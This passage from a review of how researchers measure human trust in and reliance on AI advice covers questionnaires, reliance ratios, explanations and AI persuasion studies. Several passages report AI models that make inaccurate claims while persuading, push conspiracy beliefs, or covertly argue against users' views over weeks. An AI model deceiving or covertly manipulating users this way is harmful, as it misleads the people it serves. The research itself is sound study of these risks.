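| Full-spectrum low-risk trusters | 53.7% | High trust of every kind, low perceived risk |
| Moderate trusters | 24.7% | Middling on everything |
| Uncertain distrusters | 7.4% | Middling competence trust, little warmth, low benevolence and integrity |
| Rational trusters | 6.0% | High competence trust, little warmth, low perceived risk |
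| Full-spectrum distrusters | 4.6% | Low trust of every kind, high perceived risk |
| Full-spectrum high-risk trusters | 3.7% | High trust of every kind, high perceived risk |

The participants came from online survey panels and had all used generative AI, so these shares do not describe the two countries' populations. Chinese participants were more concentrated in the largest group. However, people with the same underlying trust answered some items differently in the two countries, so simply comparing national averages would mix these response differences with differences in trust.

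### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues thought of trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. But McGrath and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the questionnaire's 12 items and found two factors, one for suspicion and one for confidence. Two earlier analyses had the same result.

Someone who answers "extremely" to all 12 items averages 4.5 after reversal, someone who answers "not at all" to all of them averages 3.5, and someone who always picks the middle averages 4. These scores are close, although the first person reports both strong confidence and strong suspicion and the second reports neither.

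But the two factors might come from the wording. All the suspicion items are worded negatively and all the confidence items positively, so people who hurry, or who tend to agree with any statement, may answer the two sets differently for reasons unrelated to trust. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The same doubt applies to the high-risk trusters, whom Sun and colleagues take as evidence that trust and distrust can coexist. There were only about 50 of them, and anyone who agreed with every statement would have been put in that group.

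However, a user might both trust and distrust the same agent. For example, they might think the agent that wrote the knee report is excellent at finding trials but suspect that its developer has tuned it to sell injections. Researchers could test the wording explanation by adding items that express a lack of suspicion in positive terms, such as "The system is open about its aims", and checking which factor they load on. Until then, reporting two scores instead of one takes little extra work.

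Different trust scales may also measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared existing scales in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* and concluded that the scales measure two separate constructs.

### Short scales and single questions

Twelve questions are too many to answer after every reply from an AI, so McGrath and colleagues looked for the most informative items and kept three. These ask how confident respondents are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. They tested this short scale on new participants, using the phone-plan stories again.

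The short scale responded to bad behaviour at least as strongly as the long one. Hidden sponsorship lowered the average by 2.4 points on the short scale and 1.6 on the long one. The short scale's alpha was 0.97. By the formula above, three items can reach that figure only if they correlate at about 0.92, so respondents were nearly answering one question three times. The short scale is fine for tracking whether trust rises or falls, but none of its three items is about honesty, so researchers can't tell from a low score whether the assistant seemed incompetent or dishonest. Researchers also should not compare scores between the two scales, because their levels differ. After the bad recommendation, average trust was 2.66 on the short scale and 3.45 on the long one.

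Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) measured trust with a single question in *Usable Is Not Enough*. Their system uses several AI agents to help researchers write literature reviews and stops at three points for the user to approve the work. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.02.

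The answers varied widely around that average, with 19 people choosing 1 or 2, 22 choosing 3, and 22 choosing 4 or 5. About a third therefore reported high trust in unchecked output after a quarter of an hour, even though the system is built around human checks. People who expected the system to save more time also tended to trust it more (rank correlation of 0.30). Perhaps both answers reflect general enthusiasm for AI.

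Some respondents may have taken "additional" in the question to mean any checking at all, and others to mean checking beyond the three compulsory approvals. Asking several questions could have shown whether the odd wording of one affected the answers. Nobody observed whether respondents who answered 4 skipped the checks. Most importantly, Islam and colleagues did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so the answers can't show whose trust was well placed. The 22 people with high trust may have judged well if nearly all the summaries were faithful to the papers, but they were overconfident if many were wrong. The question is still good evidence that users differ in trust, and that a compulsory approval button does not make everyone wary.

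### How well ratings predict behaviour

McGrath and colleagues found that trust scores strongly predicted people's intentions to use a system. In their first two studies, statistical models that included the trust score explained 70 to 88% of the variation in these intentions, and the trust score alone accounted for 20 to 42 percentage points of this. But participants had only read about the system, and they rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" just after the trust items. Much of the agreement could come from asking similar questions twice.

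Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found only a weak relationship between how much people said they trusted an automated system and how much they used it or agreed with it. Across 14 articles that reported both, the average correlation was 0.15. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so differences in stated trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in use or agreement.

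The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the extremes came from very small samples. The 0.71 came from six people, whose correlation on another measurement was −0.16. In the largest study, with 360 people, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.09 for two levels of automation. Stated trust predicted somewhat better how often people looked at the automation to check on it. That correlation was −0.31 after Patton excluded a study in which checking took extra clicks, but it is based on very few people.

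Noise explains some of the weakness. If a measure is unreliable, any correlation with it shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of behaviour)

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.9 and the behavioural measure only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.22 would appear as 0.15. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for less than 5% of the variation, so the ratings would still be a weak predictor of behaviour after correcting for noise of this size.

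The studies that Patton collected are mostly about alarms, controllers and other older automation. Newer studies also give little reason to treat trust scores as a substitute for measuring behaviour. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made an approve-or-reject decision before and after talking to an AI. The researchers measured several kinds of trust, but only trust in the AI's competence predicted the final decision, with a modest standardised coefficient of 0.21. *Show me the evidence* (2026), on AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust and agreement with the AI, but negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within the separate groups of participants. Either the groups differed so much in their average trust and agreement that pooling them reversed the sign, or something went wrong in the scoring. Either way, the 0.43 doesn't show that a person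 who trusts the AI more will follow it more.

Some of the gap between trust scores and use is real, because people have other reasons to use a machine. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators perform several simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. The aviators' scores on the Jian scale did not predict how much they used the automation. They accepted prompts to switch it on more often when their workload was high, and they handed over fast-changing tasks more readily than others. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of trust, but large enough to show the effect of workload.

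In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students said that AI systems hallucinate, reason superficially and are weak at mathematics, but they still relied on these systems heavily. The researchers attribute this to social factors that made it easier to use an AI than to approach a human expert whom the students trusted more. A questionnaire would measure these students' low trust accurately, but anyone who used it to predict their behaviour would be wrong.

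When people are asked may matter too. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that a person's general propensity to trust does not predict reliance on AI. The study therefore asked people about their trust after each decision, to test whether their answer predicts their next decision. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game in which players share a sorting task with a robot that can handle 20, 50 or 80% of the pieces. Players can change the robot's share of the work at any time, and they report their trust in the robot after every 20 pieces. This would let researchers compare trust, reliance and the robot's real ability on matching scales throughout the game.

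### What people notice but do not act on

Patton's weak correlation measures how well trust ratings predict which of two people will use a system more. A developer may instead want to know whether people trust the better of two systems more, and ratings are good at showing this. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability and found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

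*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers more direct support. People's ratings of their advisers mostly agreed with how far they relied on them. Where the two differed, the ratings were generally the better guide to the adviser's quality. Participants who never learned whether the advice was right relied on good and bad advisers alike, but they still rated the good ones somewhat higher if they had talked with the adviser rather than just received a hint. In one experiment with human advisers, people's estimates of how often each adviser erred matched the advisers' records, but their reliance and their ratings of reliability did not. Many people had evidently noticed something was wrong and followed the advice anyway. A researcher who looked only at their decisions would conclude that they had noticed nothing, and might try to fix the wrong problem.

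Trust ratings can mislead even when they are sensitive. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, showed people a system that identified objects in pictures. Participants who corrected its work by adjusting the outlines around objects trusted it less than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. All of them thought it became less accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed. When the researchers switched to a system that sorted texts by topic, participants thought it was improving, though it was not. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may also trust a system because it agrees with them. For these reasons, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) recommends against treating any trust score, high or low, as a sign of good judgement. The useful evidence is whether the score changes when the system's performance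 does.

Questionnaires are most useful for finding out people's reasons. Records of conversations show what users type next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes that they leave private beliefs largely hidden. In the study of consistently wrong assistants, the researchers instructed the AI models to make false claims, and even participants who learned to rely on the models less could not tell whether the falsehoods were honest mistakes or deliberate. Their decisions would not show that uncertainty, because a person can reject a claim in the same way whether they suspect an error or a lie.

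## Measuring reliance from the decisions people make after AI advice

Many researchers measure what people decide after an AI has advised them, because trust ratings predict behaviour poorly. In most experiments, participants answer both before and after the advice, so that researchers can separate the AI's influence from mere agreement.

### The judge-advisor design

Psychologists devised this kind of experiment to study how people take advice from each other. They call the person who has to decide the judge, and the person who gives advice the advisor. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, put an AI in the advisor's place. Their 200 participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that crowd-workers had made up. Each review involved three steps:

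1. The participant read the review, judged it genuine or fake, and rated their confidence.
2. The participant saw the AI's verdict. Half of the participants also saw which words had counted most towards that verdict, highlighted in the text.
3. The participant kept or changed the answer and rated their confidence again.

Participants judged 16 reviews and earned 12 cents for each correct answer, on top of a fixed payment. The AI normally got 86% of reviews right, but the researchers chose a set on which it was right exactly half the time. This gave them plenty of wrong advice to study, and it meant that participants could not gain by always following the AI, although they could have outside the experiment.

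If the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far it moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the person with the bad knee first puts the chance that injections will help at 30%. The agent's report puts it at 70%, and the person then settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5, because the person moved halfway. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give the person who ignored the advice an infinite score.)

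The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the report had said 32% and the person had moved to 36%, the weight would be 3, although the person had hardly changed their mind. If the advice matches the first answer, the formula divides by zero. The weight also doesn't measure whether the person was wise to move, which depends on how good the advice was.

Most experiments with AI advisors use questions with a few fixed options, such as "genuine" or "fake". He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use two simple counts for these:

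agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's / all final answers

switch fraction = answers changed to match the AI's / first answers that differed from the AI's

Fixed options are easy to score, but they hide partial changes of mind. Someone whose estimate of the chance that the injections will work rises from 30% to 45% after the advice still answers "no" when asked whether they will probably work, so the switch fraction does not capture the advice's influence.

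### Two users who agree with the AI equally often

Two users answer the same 100 questions, each with two options, and get the same ones right before they see the AI's advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **User's first answer right** | 45 | 15 |
| **User's first answer wrong** | 25 | 15 |

On their own, each user gets 60 questions right and the AI gets 70. On 60 questions the AI's answer matches the user's first answer, including 15 where that answer is wrong, and neither user changes any of these answers.

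That leaves 40 disagreements. User A switches to the AI's answer on 15 of the 25 questions where the AI is right and on 6 of the 15 where it is wrong. User B switches on 10 of the 25 and 11 of the 15. Both switch 21 times and agree with the AI on 81 final answers, so they look the same on either simple count. But A ends up with 45 + 15 + 9 = 69 correct answers and B with 45 + 10 + 4 = 59, one fewer than B would have got alone.

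Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that do tell such users apart. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of questions on which the person switched to the AI's advice, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share on which the person kept their first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong.

| Measure | User A | User B |
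| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement fraction | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Switch fraction | 21/40 = 0.53 | 21/40 = 0.53 |
| RAIR | 15/25 = 0.60 | 10/25 = 0.40 |
| RSR | 9/15 = 0.60 | 4/15 = 0.27 |
| Correct final answers | 69 | 59 |

The two ratios need to be read together, because a person who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never follows it has the reverse. Someone who decides whether to follow the AI by tossing a coin, even a biased one, will have ratios that add up to about 1. A's ratios add up to 1.20, so A has some ability to tell good advice from bad. B's add up to 0.67, so B did worse than someone tossing a coin would.

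In the hotel experiment, participants who saw no highlighted words had an average RAIR of 29.6% and an average RSR of 71.9%, so the same sum is only 101.5%. They switched on 30% of the occasions when the advice would have corrected them and on 28% of those when it would have misled them. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI advised, and that alone produces a high RSR.

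The two ratios also determine whether a person improves on the AI. If people never change an answer that the AI confirms, then

final score = AI's score + RSR × (questions only the person had right) − (1 − RAIR) × (questions only the AI had right)

For user A this gives 70 + 0.60 × 15 − 0.40 × 25 = 69. A avoided nine of the AI's mistakes but rejected ten of its correct answers, and so would have scored one point higher by accepting all 100 of the AI's answers. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for people who, with the AI's help, do better than both the AI alone and themselves alone. User A does not meet this standard, despite getting nine more answers right than without the AI.

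A person can also beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculated how often this would happen for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. If an AI is right on seven of ten two-option questions and the person accepts seven of its answers at random, the person will beat the AI about 18% of the time. In an experiment with few questions, some participants can therefore look discerning when they were only lucky.

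### Three ways to classify the same answer

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies take what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the advice with the person's final answer and ignores their first answer. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues in taking the appropriateness view, which considers only cases where just one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at first. The other two take the dominance view, from work by Cabitza and colleagues, and assess whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm.

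The user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes. The last two columns show how many of the 100 questions had each outcome for users A and B.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 15 | 15 |
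| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance | 15 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance | 6 | 11 |
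| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 9 | 4 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 45 | 45 |

The labels can be confusing. In the fourth row, a person replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one, which is appropriate reliance in the traditional view but beneficial overreliance in the dominance view. The "over" seems to mean only that the AI's answer prevailed over the person's.

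The first row matters more, because it changes the results. Under the traditional view, the 15 shared mistakes count as overreliance, although user A made each of them before seeing any advice. Adding the six times A switched to a wrong answer gives 21 of the AI's 30 wrong answers, or 70% overreliance. *Adjust for Trust*, by Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason, counts only questions where the first answer differed from the AI's, which gives 6 out of 15, or 40%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis print divides the same six by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15%. A reader who compared three studies of A, each using a different one of these measures, would wrongly conclude that overreliance had fallen sharply.

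Leaving out the shared mistakes makes sense when measuring how the advice affected people. But a hospital that wants to know how many of an AI's errors get past its doctors should include them, because the patient suffers whether or not the advice caused the doctor's mistake.

These experiments provide little evidence about how experts rely on AI. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly crowd-workers recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. People do only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they have little basis for deciding whether to overrule the AI, whereas a doctor reading a scan can draw on medical training.

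### The wrong amount of reliance and the wrong occasions

All three views judge reliance by the outcome. But if an AI is right 95% of the time on a type of question and a person is right 60% of the time, the person should follow the AI even though it will sometimes be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker. On each question, the ideal decision-maker chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's, knowing how likely each is to be right given all the available information.

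The comparison uses four scores:

- The baseline, R₀, is the score from always following whichever party is better on average. For users A and B that is the AI, with 70.
- The benchmark, R, is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The restricted benchmark, Rᵐ, is the ideal decision-maker's score if it has to side with the AI in exactly as many disagreements as the real person did.
- The behavioural score, B, is what the real person got.

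The gap between R and B then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from siding with it on the wrong questions.

If we generously assume that a close enough reading of each question would reveal which party was right, the ideal decision-maker would score 45 + 25 + 15 = 85, missing only the 15 questions that neither party got right. It would side with the AI in 25 disagreements, while each user did so in 21. If it could side with the AI only 21 times, it would score 81, so both users lose four points by relying on the AI too little. User A loses another 12 by siding with the AI on the wrong questions, and user B loses another 22 the same way. Dividing these losses by the 15 points between baseline and benchmark gives a reliance loss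 of 0.27 for each user, and a discrimination loss of 0.80 for A and 1.47 for B.

By this measure both users underrely. Schoeffer and colleagues define overreliance as accepting a larger share of the AI's answers than the AI gets right. By that definition both users overrely, because they accept 81% of the AI's answers and the AI gets 70% right. The measures disagree because of the 15 shared mistakes again. On those questions, Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker has to pick one of two wrong answers, while Schoeffer and colleagues' perfect user would override the AI every time.

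In a real experiment, nobody knows how much the available information could have revealed, so Guo and colleagues make an upper and a lower estimate of the benchmark. The upper estimate assumes that each case's details fully determine its outcome, which overstates how well an ideal decision-maker could do. The lower estimate groups similar cases, finds the best choice for each group, and tests those choices on cases that were held back.

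They then reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the US law school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. Warning such people to be more sceptical would therefore barely help, whereas telling them which kinds of question the AI tends to get wrong might help a good deal.

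Another of the experiments, by Lai and Tan, also used hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained hardly anything from the participants' first answers. No explanation could have helped people improve much on that AI, and the researchers could have learned this from a pilot study.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

People may also lean towards or away from algorithms in general. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's mistaken avoidance of algorithms after seeing them err. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a human's. These findings are compatible, since a person can prefer an algorithm until they see it make a mistake.

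Srinivasan and Thomason saw something similar within a single session. Doctors diagnosed a series of simulated patients with an AI's help, learned the correct diagnosis after each one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When a doctor's trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise. The rejections at low trust fit algorithm aversion, although some of the doctors may have distrusted the AI from the start.

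Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research indicating that people may also be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective questions. People who overrate their own competence may fail to rely on an AI when they should, according to He and colleagues.

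Aversion and appreciation describe how much people rely on algorithms. Users A and B relied on the AI equally often, but their scores differed by ten points, so a population could lose its aversion completely without making better decisions.

### Explanations

Having the AI explain its advice is the most popular remedy for bad reliance. Explanations often make people follow the AI more, although in theory a bad explanation should help them spot bad advice.

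In the hotel experiment, highlighted words raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR hardly changed, falling from 71.9% to 69.5%. People who saw the highlighting therefore switched in 39% of the cases where switching helped them and 31% of the cases where it hurt. The other group had no real gap between these rates, which suggests that the highlighting helped a little. Participants with highlighting gained 2.5 percentage points in accuracy between their first and final answers, while those without it lost 1.6. Those with highlighting still got only 56% of the reviews right.

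In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only which features had mattered, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. The estimates are very imprecise, so the drop in RSR could be anywhere from 1 to 25%. Still, the opposite changes in the two ratios suggest that examples mainly made people more likely to follow the AI.

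A combined score can hide a tendency to follow the AI, because if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will improve their score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

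Schoeffer and colleagues use a hypothetical AI that is right 70% of the time to show that equal accuracy scores can be misleading. Without explanations, people accept half of the AI's answers, and 50% of their final decisions are correct. With one explanation, they accept only 30% of the answers, all of them correct, while with another they accept 90% and reject only correct ones. Both explanations raise the accuracy of people's decisions to 60%. They would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy, although people given the second explanation no longer catch any of the AI's mistakes.

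People may also use explanations instead of checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants received an AI's advice, its explanations and the underlying evidence. Those who used the evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less, and those who used the explanations more tended to report relying on it more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The differences were small, and probably reflect which people chose to check as much as the effect of checking.

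### Making people stop and think

Another approach, cognitive forcing, is to design the system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. They might have to wait before answering, or commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few methods with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, along with second opinions and explanations that set out a deduction. They list no effect for showing the AI's uncertainty or for explanations based on features or examples. Each entry rests on only a few studies, which rarely measured whether people did the thinking the design was supposed to force.

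Checking an AI's advice takes effort, and people put in more of it when they have more to lose. For example, they check an AI's draft of an email to their boss more carefully than its opinion on whether a tweet sounds cheerful. Most experiments pay a few cents per correct answer, so they probably overstate how carelessly people would follow advice about their own health.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to apply such methods only when people needed them. They gave each person 30 problems. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. If someone's latest trust rating was below 5, the AI's next piece of advice came with a few sentences supporting it. If the rating was above 8, the advice came with reasons it might be wrong.

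Supporting explanations at moments of low trust reduced total inappropriate reliance by 9 to 38%, depending on the task and on how well the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. The reduction was largest when the AI was overconfident. Counter-explanations at moments of high trust reduced inappropriate reliance by 19 to 36%. When people saw a supporting explanation every time, they benefited less, and the doctors' final diagnoses got worse. A compulsory ten-second pause at moments of high trust also helped, but a ten-second message at moments of low trust saying that the AI was "thinking" did not.

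"Total inappropriate reliance" is the rate of overreliance plus the rate of underreliance, so lower is better. On two-option questions, a person who switched by tossing a coin would score 100%, while user A scores 80% and user B scores 133%. In a further test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, people at moments of very low or very high trust scored 83.5% without help, not much better than a coin toss, and 68.2% with explanations matched to their trust. The explanations made a worthwhile difference, also raising accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%.

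These groups had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors each. The explanations may also have changed people's trust, which would make moments of low trust not quite comparable between groups. The biggest practical obstacle is that the AI needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from the AI's recent accuracy and similar records, but their best methods for spotting moments of high or low trust scored only 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Outside an experiment, users also seldom learn straight away whether the advice was right.

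A company that wanted people to use its product more could also abuse the method by having the AI argue harder whenever users doubted it and leaving out the counter-explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason say they do not condone using such models of trust to manipulate people, and they recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

Srinivasan and Thomason found a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust level and switch rate. They first grouped all decisions by trust level and averaged each group, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict the weak link Patton found between trust ratings and behaviour. Across individual people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a correlation of 0.425 between answers to a trust questionnaire and following the AI's advice. That accounts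 for 18% of the variation, which is more than Patton found with older automation.

### What asking for a first answer changes

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. Hardly anyone records an answer first outside a laboratory. A person who asks an AI agent about knee injections just reads its report, and a doctor may see a scan with the AI's assessment already on it.

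Requiring a first answer is itself a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the problem before they see the AI's advice. Once they have committed to an answer, they may be reluctant to change it. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this is partly why their participants so rarely took good advice. If so, the method underestimates how much people rely on AI in daily life.

The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Tejeda and colleagues asked people to identify everyday things in pictures, such as animals and vehicles. Some answered once before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others saw it straight away. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions and made more mistakes. The share of suggestions they accepted was closer to the share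 that were right, 59%, so by that standard they relied on the AI by a more suitable amount, but they were worse at choosing which suggestions to accept. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between seeing the AI's prediction at once and making their own first.

Researchers can avoid the problem by showing the advice immediately, but then they don't record the person's first answer, which RAIR and RSR need. If the final answer matches the AI's, they can't tell whether the advice changed it. They can try to estimate the missing answer. Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model that infers how people rely on an AI without asking them to answer alone, and Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on the answers of people who had no AI. Researchers can also compare people who got the advice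 with similar people who didn't. This shows how much the advice changed answers on average, but not whose answers it changed, so it can't distinguish a user like A from a user like B.

Many people consult an AI because they have no answer yet. Someone who has never heard of knee injections can still tick "probably won't work" if an experimenter requires an answer, and all the formulas will count that guess as an opinion. If the person drops the guess as soon as the report arrives, RAIR or RSR will record a change of mind, even though the person barely had an opinion to begin with. The formulas also require a right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have tested these measures mostly on questions with a fixed answer that people can accept or reject, while much of what generative AI produces has no single correct version. The fraction of people who switch answers also can't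 describe how a reader might accept a report's figures, doubt its recommendation and forget its warnings.

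## Measuring how far conversation with an AI changes people's minds

Researchers can measure how far an AI changes people's minds even on questions with no right answer, such as whether the state should pay everyone a basic income. They define the AI's influence as the difference between people's opinions after a conversation with it and what those opinions would have been without the conversation. A large difference is not evidence that people were right to change their minds, so some researchers run similar experiments with factual questions.

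### How researchers isolate an AI's influence

In the standard design, participants report their opinion before and after a conversation with an AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them to take one side, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

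influence = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

The control group matters because people often answer the same question differently the second time. Suppose average support for a policy, on a 100-point scale, rises from 50 to 62 among people who talk with an AI and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The AI then accounts for 10 of the 12 points. Those 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten went from complete opposition to complete support.

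If a question has only two answers, researchers can count the share of people who end up agreeing with the AI. This rate of successful persuasion also needs a baseline, since some people would have changed their answer anyway. Confidence ratings detect smaller changes, such as when someone keeps an answer but is no longer sure of it. To find out whether a change lasts, researchers have to question the same people again weeks or months later.

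Studies that use different rating scales often report influence in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's answer and the average answer.

### What makes an AI persuasive

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that conversations with GPT-4 could durably weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, including those about faked moon landings and vaccines. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

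Much of the persuasion seems to come from facts, or from claims that look like facts. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, while models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Giving a model personal details about the participant added only 0.4 points. But the extra claims were often less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to supply facts and evidence, and 78% of the time under the other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive.

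*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of people, including some who persuade others for a living. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

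| Persuader | Points of influence, compared with a control group |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in influence, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

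The limit on length and speed also made the AI seem less understanding and less enjoyable to talk to, so the experiment shows that length and speed matter, but not that claims alone explain why. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, suggest that confident wording also helps. In their experiments, AI persuaders used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than people did, and persuaders who used them more tended to succeed more. But in the comparison with debaters, the AI used fewer such words than its human opponents and still won, so confident wording is unlikely to explain AI's persuasiveness in general.

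### Familiar assistants and fading effects

None of these persuaders had talked with the participants before. An assistant that someone uses every day might have more influence because the user has come to trust it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with a chatbot platform built for the study. The 3,160 participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

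For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would shift the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. For comparison, Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations in nine trials of AI conversations about conspiracy theories.

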